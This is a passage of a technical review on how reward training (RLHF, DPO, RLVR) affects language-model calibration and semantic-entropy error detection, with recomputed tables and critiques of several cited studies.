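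Copying also complicates comparisons between training methods. In the experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, the SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so part of the difference in their token confidence may come from the reasoning and not from the reward. To separate the two effects, a team would have to compare both models with reasoning, or both without it.

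## Testing calibration before and after reward training

The theory predicts that reward training makes a model overconfident on questions it can't answer with certainty, but not by how much, or whether every kind of confidence is affected. To find out, a team has to compare the trained model with a checkpoint from before that training.

### The test procedure

The team needs two checkpoints of the same model, one saved just before reward training and one just after. Comparing unrelated models mixes the effect of reward training with differences in size, architecture and data. A team that has only the finished model can still measure its calibration, but can't attribute the result to a training stage.

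Both checkpoints should get the same prompts and questions, none of them from the training data. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples before every question for all their models, and added written format instructions for the instruction-tuned ones. If a team changes the format between the two tests, even slightly, it could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of training. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply and calibration on that option became much worse, even for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters.

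The sampling settings also have to match. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favors likely tokens, so the samples agree more often. Even with 50 samples, an agreement rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065. Averages over thousands of questions are less noisy, and Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions per dataset.

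For each answer, the team should record the token probability, the agreement between samples, and the confidence the model states, because training can move these measures in different directions. The team should also test the model with or without written reasoning, depending on how they will use it.

The evaluation starts with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve lies below it. Under the curve, Nakkiran and colleagues draw separate histograms of confidence for right and wrong answers. If the two histograms have the same shape, confidence can't identify errors, even if the curve follows the diagonal. Yaldiz and colleagues likewise argue that ECE should be shown with the histogram, since scores that all fall in a narrow range have little practical use. Accuracy, ECE and AUROC then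 summarize each checkpoint.

### How ECE can fall while overconfidence grows

An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. For example, an overconfident model that is right 80% of the time can have an ECE of at most 0.20. Nakkiran and colleagues drew this limit on a plot of their overconfident models and found little other relation between accuracy and calibration error.

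Reward training usually raises accuracy, which lowers the highest expected calibration error (ECE) that overconfidence can produce. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right 40% of the time, so its ECE is 0.50. After training, it gives every answer 0.98 and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE falls to 0.38, even though it is now more confident in every answer, including the wrong ones.

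To deal with this, Ma and colleagues report a second number, the positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE}=\sum_{m:\ \mathrm{conf}(B_m)>\mathrm{acc}(B_m)}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

PCE helps when a model is underconfident on some answers and overconfident on others. Training may then remove the underconfidence, which lowers ECE, while the overconfidence gets worse. But if every bin is overconfident to begin with, PCE equals ECE and falls along with it. Dividing PCE by the error rate handles both cases:

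| | Confidence and accuracy | ECE | PCE | PCE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 0.90 on all answers (40% right) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| First model, after | 0.98 on all answers (60% right) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second model, before | 0.60 on half (90% right), 0.80 on half (50% right) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Second model, after | 0.80 on half (90% right), 0.95 on half (55% right) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

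The last column is easiest to understand for the first model. Before training, its confidence implies 10 errors per 100 answers, but it makes 60. After training, its confidence implies 2 errors, but it makes 40. Actual errors fell by a third and implied errors fell by four fifths, so the ratio of actual to implied errors rose from 6 to 20.

Many papers publish only accuracy and ECE. If no bin is underconfident, ECE divided by the error rate gives the same ratio, and accuracy plus ECE gives the mean confidence.

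### Preference training

The earliest results concern RLHF. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports a quick experiment on RLHF models trained from the paper's own base models to be helpful and harmless. The base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but the RLHF models looked very miscalibrated.

The researchers largely corrected the miscalibration by dividing the models' logits by a temperature of 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. With two options, this turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.90 into 0.71. The same temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly and left most of the information in them. The researchers warned that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

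OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar comparison for a much larger model. GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain this, since OpenAI also found that the pretrained and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

A model can be less well calibrated than its pretrained checkpoint and still be well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. Only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right. These are two different models, so the comparison can't show what RLHF did to either.

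Raising the temperature doesn't fix the confidence a model expresses in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, models still preferred phrases expressing certainty to those expressing doubt. The reward models used in RLHF may be one cause. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave an average score of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers that expressed certainty, and −1.86 to hedged answers. A language model trained on such scores would learn to leave out expressions of doubt, regardless of how the training affected its token probabilities.

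These early tests show that RLHF can damage calibration, but the models are old, they mostly answered multiple-choice questions, and each paper covers one developer's training. In the broadest later test, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of open Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given open-ended questions from four datasets, which covered grade-school math, mostly competition-level math, trivia, and factual questions chosen for their difficulty. The models answered in a short phrase or a full sentence, and on the math sets also after written reasoning. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agreed.

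Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. With written reasoning, however, instruction-tuned models were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder math set, so a team that tested only easy problems would misjudge the direction of the error on harder ones.

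The instruction-tuned models went through different mixtures of SFT, preference training and RL, so it is hard to tell which stage harmed their calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further with SFT, and one trained with the same SFT and then DPO. The SFT model was better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that DPO caused the difference.

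This is the cleanest evidence that preference training harms calibration, because the questions, prompts and measure of confidence stayed the same. But it comes from only one 7-billion-parameter model and one DPO run. DPO can keep sharpening the probabilities throughout training, so a shorter run or different preference data might do less harm.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

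Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on math problems. They used its non-thinking mode, which skips long reasoning. The variance of the model's confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 as its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also report that PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

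The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but its reported values near 0.9 are almost certainly averages over tokens. A solution of 1,000 tokens could reach a product of 0.88 only if its tokens had an average probability of 0.99987. An average over tokens mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, because most tokens in a worked solution are routine. It can still rank answers, but there is little reason to expect it to equal the chance that the answer is right.

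The average confidence above 0.98 is also inconsistent with the calibration results. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. After GRPO, accuracy on AIME24 was 42.5% and ECE was 0.370, so mean confidence there was at most 0.795. The higher figure must come from other questions or a different calculation.

The PCE figures also have problems. In the paper's results table, 0.312 and 0.362 are averages over five math benchmarks, and the values for AIME24 alone are 0.431 and 0.505. Several published PCEs are also larger than the corresponding ECEs, which is impossible under the formula. Ma and colleagues may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by the total.

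ECE and accuracy don't depend on how they calculated PCE, so they allow an independent check:

| Average over five math benchmarks | Token confidence, start | Token confidence, GRPO | Verbalized, start | Verbalized, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE as published | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| ECE ÷ error rate | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
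| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

(The paper's summary gives 0.796 for the first AUROC, but its five benchmark scores average 0.776.)

ECE fell on all five benchmarks for both kinds of confidence. For verbalized confidence, even PCE fell, because accuracy rose by 11 points. But ECE divided by the error rate rose on all five benchmarks for both kinds of confidence, so the conclusion that GRPO made the model more overconfident for its level of accuracy holds up. A team that looked only at ECE would conclude that GRPO had improved calibration. For token confidence, the average change is small. It is also uncertain on the smaller benchmarks, where repeated samples of 30 problems have to fill all the bins.

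The AUROCs matter more to a team that wants to find errors. Token confidence discriminated slightly less well after training but is still useful. Verbalized confidence started weak and ended close to chance. In a separate run on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. Greater overconfidence therefore doesn't imply worse discrimination, so both are worth measuring.

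Yaldiz and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO directly. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples each of commonsense questions and of content moderation, where the model labels a message as safe or unsafe. Confidence was the probability of the answer token. The largest model gave these results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset:

| Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA | Start | After SFT | After GRPO |
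|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| ECE, in percentage points | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Errors per 100 answers | 19.5 | 18.7 | 16.2 |
| Errors per 100 that its confidence implies | 2.7 | 12.7 | 1.4 |

The last row assumes that no bin is underconfident. This is nearly true for the starting and GRPO models, whose confidence is almost always close to 1, but less certain for the SFT model.

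GRPO lowered ECE by 2 points but raised accuracy by more, so mean confidence rose. The same calculation for all three model sizes and four test sets shows that GRPO raised mean confidence in 11 of 12 cases. After GRPO, the two smaller models had a mean confidence of almost exactly 100% on both moderation datasets. Yaldiz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the histograms, which barely changed after GRPO.

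The result is best described as GRPO failing to correct the models' overconfidence. The starting models were already extremely overconfident, so GRPO had little room to make them worse. SFT reduced their overconfidence, including on datasets they hadn't trained on. On XSTest, a second moderation dataset, the 8B model's ECE was 15.5 at the start, 6.8 after SFT and 13.5 after GRPO.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Only the GRPO models reasoned before answering, and reasoning by itself pushes the answer token's probability toward 1. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which tends to make the results look better than they are. They report no AUROC, so it is unknown whether, among answers with confidence near 1, correct ones still tend to get slightly higher confidence than wrong ones.

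Neither RLVR experiment started from a calibrated base model. Yaldiz and colleagues expect the same outcome with a calibrated one but haven't tested it. They reason that rewarding a correct answer raises its probability even if 0.7 was the appropriate value.

### Reasoning models that state their confidence

Some evidence seems to point the other way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Reasoning models reason at length in writing before they answer, and developers commonly train them with RLVR. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score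 and AUROC than its counterpart.

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly, while the ordinary GLM-4 answered 64% correctly. GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The three exceptions all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and stated 85%. The options provided evidence of errors that open-ended questions don't, so a team that tests on multiple-choice questions and deploys on open-ended ones could overestimate discrimination.

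The study doesn't show that RL improves calibration, because the reasoning models and ordinary models differ in more than RL. The ordinary models had also gone through post-training. One of the best-calibrated reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen, learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1 and had no RL of its own.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to the reasoning itself, and three of their experiments support this. In the first, they added three examples of long deliberation to ordinary models' prompts and changed nothing else. On trivia questions, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Training can't explain these improvements because the weights stayed the same.

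Another experiment edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen on trivia questions and then asked for the confidence again:

| Reasoning that the model received | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without its detours, the reasoning no longer improved ECE. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved its AUROC, because it then used almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, and its answers at 95% were generally right.

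The researchers also stopped the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. Reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the reasoning went on, while ordinary models' confidence didn't consistently improve. Forcing the reasoning models to continue past the point where they would have stopped didn't reliably help.

A fourth comparison would be the most direct, because Qwen3-32B can run with or without long reasoning on the same weights. On trivia questions, its ECE was 0.063 with reasoning and 0.207 without it. However, the paper's tables list identical scores on every dataset for Qwen3 with reasoning and for QwQ, a different model. One row is probably a copying error, so this comparison is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

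These findings are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, who kept the style of reasoning fixed and found that verbalized confidence became less informative after RL. Yoon and colleagues mostly varied the reasoning, and verbalized confidence became more informative. RLVR could therefore harm a model's verbalized confidence through the reward and also improve it by teaching the model to deliberate. To separate these effects, someone would have to take a model that already reasons at length and test it before and after RLVR. The open model Olmo 3 has checkpoints from each stage that would allow this.

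So far, the benefit of long reasoning applies only to verbalized confidence. Long reasoning makes the answer token nearly certain, and in tests by Nakkiran and colleagues it disrupted the calibration of agreement among sampled answers in base models.

Ordinary instruction-tuned models are poorly calibrated, and reasoning models that improve on them can still be overconfident. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues studied rarely stated a confidence below 55%, even on questions they got wrong about half the time. Two papers from September 2026 still treat overconfidence as normal in such models. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with RLVR as systematically overconfident and argues that rewarding correctness doesn't by itself produce calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that these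 models' stated confidences cluster in a narrow range, which leaves few alternatives for later training to reinforce.

### Guessing by frontier models

Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish checkpoints from before reward training, so outsiders can't run the before-and-after test on them. But outsiders can measure how often the finished models guess. For example, they can take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

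RLVR could contribute to guessing because, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else gives an uncertain model an incentive to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. If wrong answers were scored −1, guessing would earn more on average than declining only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

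But comparing the guessing rates of finished models can't show how much of the guessing comes from RL. The models differ in their pretraining data, size, fine-tuning examples and instructions about when to decline, as well as in their rewards. Even two models from one developer may differ in much more than their RL. Each model's rate also covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates are based on different sets of questions.

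A guessing rate also doesn't measure calibration. A model that answers every question but gives its wild guesses 10% confidence is well calibrated if one in ten of those guesses is right, and a monitor could filter them out. A model that declines most of the questions it can't answer may still give its few wrong answers 99% confidence, and the monitor would let them through.

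## Detecting errors by semantic entropy after reward training

A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. The semantic entropy method samples several answers to the same question and flags them as doubtful if they differ in meaning. Reward training tends to make answers more alike, so whether the method still works depends on how many of its errors the model now repeats each time it is asked.

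### The procedure

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, describe the usual way to estimate semantic entropy, which has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Compute the entropy of the group sizes.
4. Flag the question if the entropy is above a threshold, which the team chooses on questions with known answers.

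The second step usually uses another model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), this model compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and the representative entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none of them. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions.

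The third step uses the ordinary entropy formula, with each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose that ten replies to "What is the capital of Canada?" split into five for Toronto, three for Ottawa and two for Montreal. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}=-0.5\log0.5-0.3\log0.3-0.2\log0.2=1.03\text{ nats}.$$

The maximum semantic entropy for ten answers is 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag this question. Ten identical answers give 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the method can't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

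The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. If the entailment model mistakenly merges Ottawa with Montreal, the entropy falls to 0.69. If it splits the Toronto answers into groups of three and two because some add a detail about Ontario, the entropy rises to 1.37.

Ten samples can also miss real uncertainty. If a model gives a second answer 5% of the time, its true entropy is 0.20, but all ten samples agree in 60% of tests ($0.95^{10}$), which gives an estimate of 0. Another version of the method weights each meaning by the probabilities of the sampled answers that express it. This doesn't help when all the sampled answers have one meaning, because that meaning's weight is rescaled to 1 and the estimate is still 0.

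### Whether reward training narrows the answers

Token entropy is easy to log during training, but it can be misleading about the variety of final answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared five RLVR models with the checkpoints they started from. They sampled 32 responses to each question in five math benchmarks and measured both kinds of entropy:

| RLVR model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
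|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason, 7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason, 14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO, 32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark, while token entropy rose for two models and fell for three. The two measures also rank models differently. Skywork-OR1 ended with lower token entropy but higher answer entropy than the 7B AceReason model, which started from the same checkpoint.

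Token entropy can rise while answer entropy falls, because a model can be undecided about how to word or order its steps and still arrive at the same number. DAPO's responses also grew from about 1,400 tokens to 5,000. Multiplying average length by average token entropy suggests that the total uncertainty in a response rose more than fivefold, while the entropy of its final answers fell by more than half. Stable or rising token entropy during RLVR therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy will still work.

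Answer entropy fell as accuracy rose, so the fall doesn't prove damage either. A more accurate model gives fewer of the varied wrong answers that raise entropy, and this doesn't make an error detector worse.

It is more worrying when answers converge without becoming more accurate. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked for this by drawing 256 responses to each math problem from two small Qwen2.5 models, before and after RLVR. They grouped the problems by how often the original model had solved them and computed the entropy of the final answers in each group. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on problems the original model had never or almost never solved.

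The drop on those hardest problems must come from wrong answers becoming more alike, because accuracy barely improved. In the smaller model's training set, RLVR raised the success rate by only 0.5 percentage points on problems the model had never solved, and by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues point out that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, so updates from easier problems largely determine what happens on the hard ones.

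This is the most direct evidence that RLVR makes errors more repeatable, but it covers only mathematics and models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the 1.5B pair, Kim and colleagues also used a different prompt format after training, which could have contributed to the change. The 3B pair showed the same pattern with the same format throughout.

The loss of variety has a different effect on questions with many right answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of such problems, including graph coloring and short programs, with a checker that identifies which solution the model found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of problem, and the variety of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem. Finished commercial models can be just as repetitive.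 GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 128 graph-coloring problems at one difficulty level on each of eight attempts, but found an average of only 1.16 distinct colorings per problem.

This loss could even help error detection, because different correct answers to the same question raise semantic entropy without any error. But d'Aliberti and colleagues measured variety only among correct solutions, so their results don't show how varied the errors are.

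### How often all the samples agree

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) studies the failure more directly by measuring the single-group rate, the share of questions on which all ten sampled answers fall into one group. This rate can be calculated without an answer key. The main test used Qwen3-14B and 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, with answers cut off at 40 tokens. The single-group rate was 40%.

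Liu then compared models from different stages of training on the first 200 questions:

| Models | Measure | Base | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Single-group rate | 1.0% | not public | 28.5% |
| | Mean number of groups | 9.26 | not public | 3.58 |
| Zephyr, from Mistral 7B (SFT, then DPO) | Single-group rate | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| | Mean number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
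| Tulu 3, from Llama 3.1 8B (SFT, then DPO and RLVR) | Single-group rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| | Mean number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Something in post-training must have caused the large difference for Qwen3-14B, but nobody outside the developer can tell which stage did, because the checkpoint after SFT isn't public.

Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO and not SFT, but the other two lineages support this only weakly. In the Zephyr lineage, the single-group rates correspond to 0, 3 and 8 of 200 questions. Even if all three questions from the SFT stage were among the later eight, a two-sided test of the increase would give a p-value of 0.06. The mean number of groups is a more sensitive measure, and it fell by about as much during SFT as during DPO. In the Tulu 3 lineage, it fell during SFT and then rose during DPO and RLVR.

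The three lineages show that reward training doesn't always produce a high single-group rate. Tulu 3 went through both DPO and RLVR, but its sampled answers all fell into a single group on only one question in 200. Liu suggests that differences in the preference data and the added RLVR stage may explain this, but the comparison can't separate their effects from those of differences in the underlying model.

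### How the grouping method changes the result

All the rates so far come from a crude comparison of spelling. Liu lists the two-character sequences in each answer and links two answers if they share at least 40% of all the sequences found in the pair. By this rule, "The capital is Toronto." and "The capital is Ottawa." count as the same answer, since they share about half of their sequences. The rule can also treat two wordings of the same fact as different answers.

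Other grouping methods give very different rates for the same models:

| Model | Grouping method | Questions | Single-group rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Character overlap | 790 | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | Embedding similarity | 790 | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | Character overlap | first 200 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Mutual entailment, three judging models | first 200 | 6–9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Character overlap | first 200 | 1% |
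| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Embedding similarity, two embedding models | 50 | 78% and 92% |

An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar numbers count as the same. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, embeddings put all the answers to most questions in a single group, while character overlap almost never does. Liu describes character overlap as the most conservative of the measures, but entailment, the standard choice for semantic entropy, gave much lower single-group rates.

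Entailment can also be too strict. Liu applied it to 30 questions for which the embeddings had placed all the answers to each question in one group, and only 19% of the answer pairs entailed each other. Two replies can agree that swallowed watermelon seeds are harmless and still fail this test because one mentions fiber.

The two embedding models also differ on which questions have varied answers. Across the 50 questions, the correlation between their group counts was only 0.033. Liu takes this as a sign of robustness, since both methods find a high rate overall. But the low correlation is a problem for a monitor, which has to pick out particular questions.

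Some of the figures also conflict. In the main text, the single-group rate rises as the similarity threshold gets stricter, but in the appendix it falls. The appendix must be right, because a stricter threshold can split groups but never merge them. In a separate test of Mistral-7B-Instruct, 63% of 30 questions had a single group at a character-overlap threshold of 0.6. That is hard to reconcile with 1% of 200 questions at the looser threshold of 0.4, unless the settings differed in some other way.

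The rate also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200. Longer answers share less of their wording, so the drop may be little evidence that the answers differed more in meaning.

The increase from 1.0% to 28.5% for Qwen3-14B is large enough that post-training probably made its answers more alike. But the exact rates are of little use for other models, question sets or ways of grouping answers.

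### What a single group means for finding errors

Liu reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on single-group questions. Any model would get this result, because every such question has an entropy of 0 by definition, so all the scores are tied.

How well semantic entropy detects errors depends on whether the single-group answers are wrong less often than the others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and its sampled answers form a single group on 40 of the questions. For simplicity, assume the other 60 all have the same positive entropy.

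| | Errors are rare in single groups | Errors are equally common everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 40 single-group questions | 3 | 12 |
| Errors among the other 60 | 27 | 18 |
| Errors found by reviewing those 60 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| AUROC on all 100 questions | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Both models have a single-group rate of 40%, but semantic entropy is a useful monitor only for the first, where agreement among sampled answers is good evidence that the answer is right. Reviewing the second model's 60 flagged questions finds no more errors than reviewing 60 picked at random.

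On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-14B was closer to the second case. With answers grouped by character overlap, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.548 over all 790 questions and only 0.572 on the questions with more than one group. Because the method did poorly even where the answers varied, most of the weakness must have another cause. The dataset is an obvious candidate, since a model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it.

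Liu's comparison with the base model doesn't show whether training made semantic entropy worse at detecting errors, because it covers only the variety of answers. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per ten samples, so nearly every question had an entropy close to the maximum. A score that is high for every question is no better at finding errors than one that is always zero. If semantic entropy didn't detect errors on this dataset before training, then training may have done it little harm there.

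Semantic entropy works better on ordinary factual questions. Li and colleagues tested it on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three question-answering datasets, and found AUROCs from 0.657 to 0.778. The method therefore retains some value after post-training, but they didn't test earlier checkpoints, so we can't tell how much it lost.

They also measured the failure as a share of errors rather than of all questions, which is the measure that matters most for monitoring. In a pilot on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical responses on about 12% of the questions where it hallucinated. Identical responses have zero semantic entropy, so no positive threshold can flag those errors. Errors that the model repeated in different words would also be missed.

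But identical responses alone can't explain the overall result. If all the other errors had had higher entropy than every right answer, the AUROC would have been at least 0.88. It was 0.705 for this model and dataset, so many of those errors must also have had low entropy, or many right answers must have had high entropy.

### Training a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues propose fixing the problem with further training. For each question, they generate several rewordings of the correct answer and use a language model to check that the meaning hasn't changed. One method is SFT on all the rewordings, so the model learns to spread its probability over them. The other is DPO on lists of answers, where the preferred list contains varied wordings and the rejected list contains near-copies.

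It isn't obvious why this should help, since semantic entropy ignores wording and every training answer to a question has the same meaning. Li and colleagues found that the wording became more varied on all questions, but the meaning became less consistent mainly when the model was hallucinating. A plausible reason is that the model can reword a fact it knows without changing the meaning, but has no fixed answer to keep to when it is guessing.

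They compared these methods with ordinary SFT on one answer per question. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged here over the three datasets:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.736 |
| Diverse SFT | 0.726 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.749 |
| Diverse DPO | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.753 | 0.746 |
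| Diverse SFT, then diverse DPO | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.761 |

The combined method beat both no training and ordinary SFT in all nine pairings of model and dataset, but ordinary SFT accounts for about half of the average gain over no training. Diverse SFT and diverse DPO are less reliable when used separately. For Mistral on SQuAD, diverse SFT scored 0.710 and diverse DPO 0.698, compared with 0.749 for ordinary SFT and 0.708 for no training.

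Each row measures detection of that model's own errors, and training changes which questions a model gets wrong. A team that tries this should therefore check accuracy as well as AUROC, and retest after any later reward training, which could make the answers converge again.

### Using the method on a trained model

A team should first measure its model's single-group rate on its own kind of questions, with the prompt, temperature and answer length it will use in deployment. With 200 questions, a rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Models trained with methods that directly reward low semantic entropy are especially likely to have a high rate.

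Grouping works better on short answers. In their calibration tests, Nakkiran and colleagues reduced each response to its bare answer before comparing it with others. This removes the extra details that cause errors in entailment models and the shared phrasing that inflates character overlap. The team should then read a few dozen groups to check that they match what a person would call the same answer.

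Liu recommends treating sampling-based methods as unreliable when the single-group rate exceeds 5%. That cutoff is hard to defend, because Mistral-7B-Instruct would fall below it under one grouping method and far above it under another. The cutoff also doesn't account for whether the agreed answers are right, and a model that answers easy questions correctly every time should have a high rate.

A better test is to measure, on a set of questions with known answers, the share of errors that occur when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. These errors have zero semantic entropy, so if they make up 20% of the total, no positive threshold can catch more than 80% of errors. The team can then decide whether it can accept missing that many.

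If they aren't, raising the temperature or drawing more samples is the easiest thing to try, but the gains are likely to be small. In Liu's tests on 50 questions with five samples each, the single-group rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3, 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. On the full dataset, going from three samples to ten lowered the rate only from 46% to 40%. High temperatures can also make the answers worse.

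#### Signals that need no variety

Token entropy can be computed from a single response, so it still differs between questions on which all the samples agree. On Liu's single-group questions it had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.587 on the rest. This is better than chance but too weak to rely on alone. The correctness labels came from a 3-billion-parameter model that agreed with the dataset's reference answers only 77% of the time, so small differences between these scores mean little.

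Token entropy did better on grade-school math, with an AUROC of 0.724. But response length alone reached 0.849, and adding entropy raised that by only 0.002. On TruthfulQA, length was close to useless. A team should therefore compare any fallback with simple measures such as length, separately for each kind of task.

Entropy averaged over a long response is also a weak signal because much of it can come from words that have little to do with the answer. A model may split its probability between "So" and "Thus" when the next number is already settled. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separated uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content. In models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, connecting words and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy.

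Leaving those tokens out could discard useful information. "Wait" often comes before a reversal in the reasoning, and Papamichalis and Ruane found in one distilled reasoning model that the choice of connecting word carried information about what followed. Their practical tests were about shortening the reasoning, so it is still unknown whether a content-only entropy finds more errors.

Reward training also lowers token entropy. In the Zephyr models, the average fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, and it varied less across questions. A threshold set before training would flag far fewer cases afterward, so the team has to set it again for the final checkpoint.

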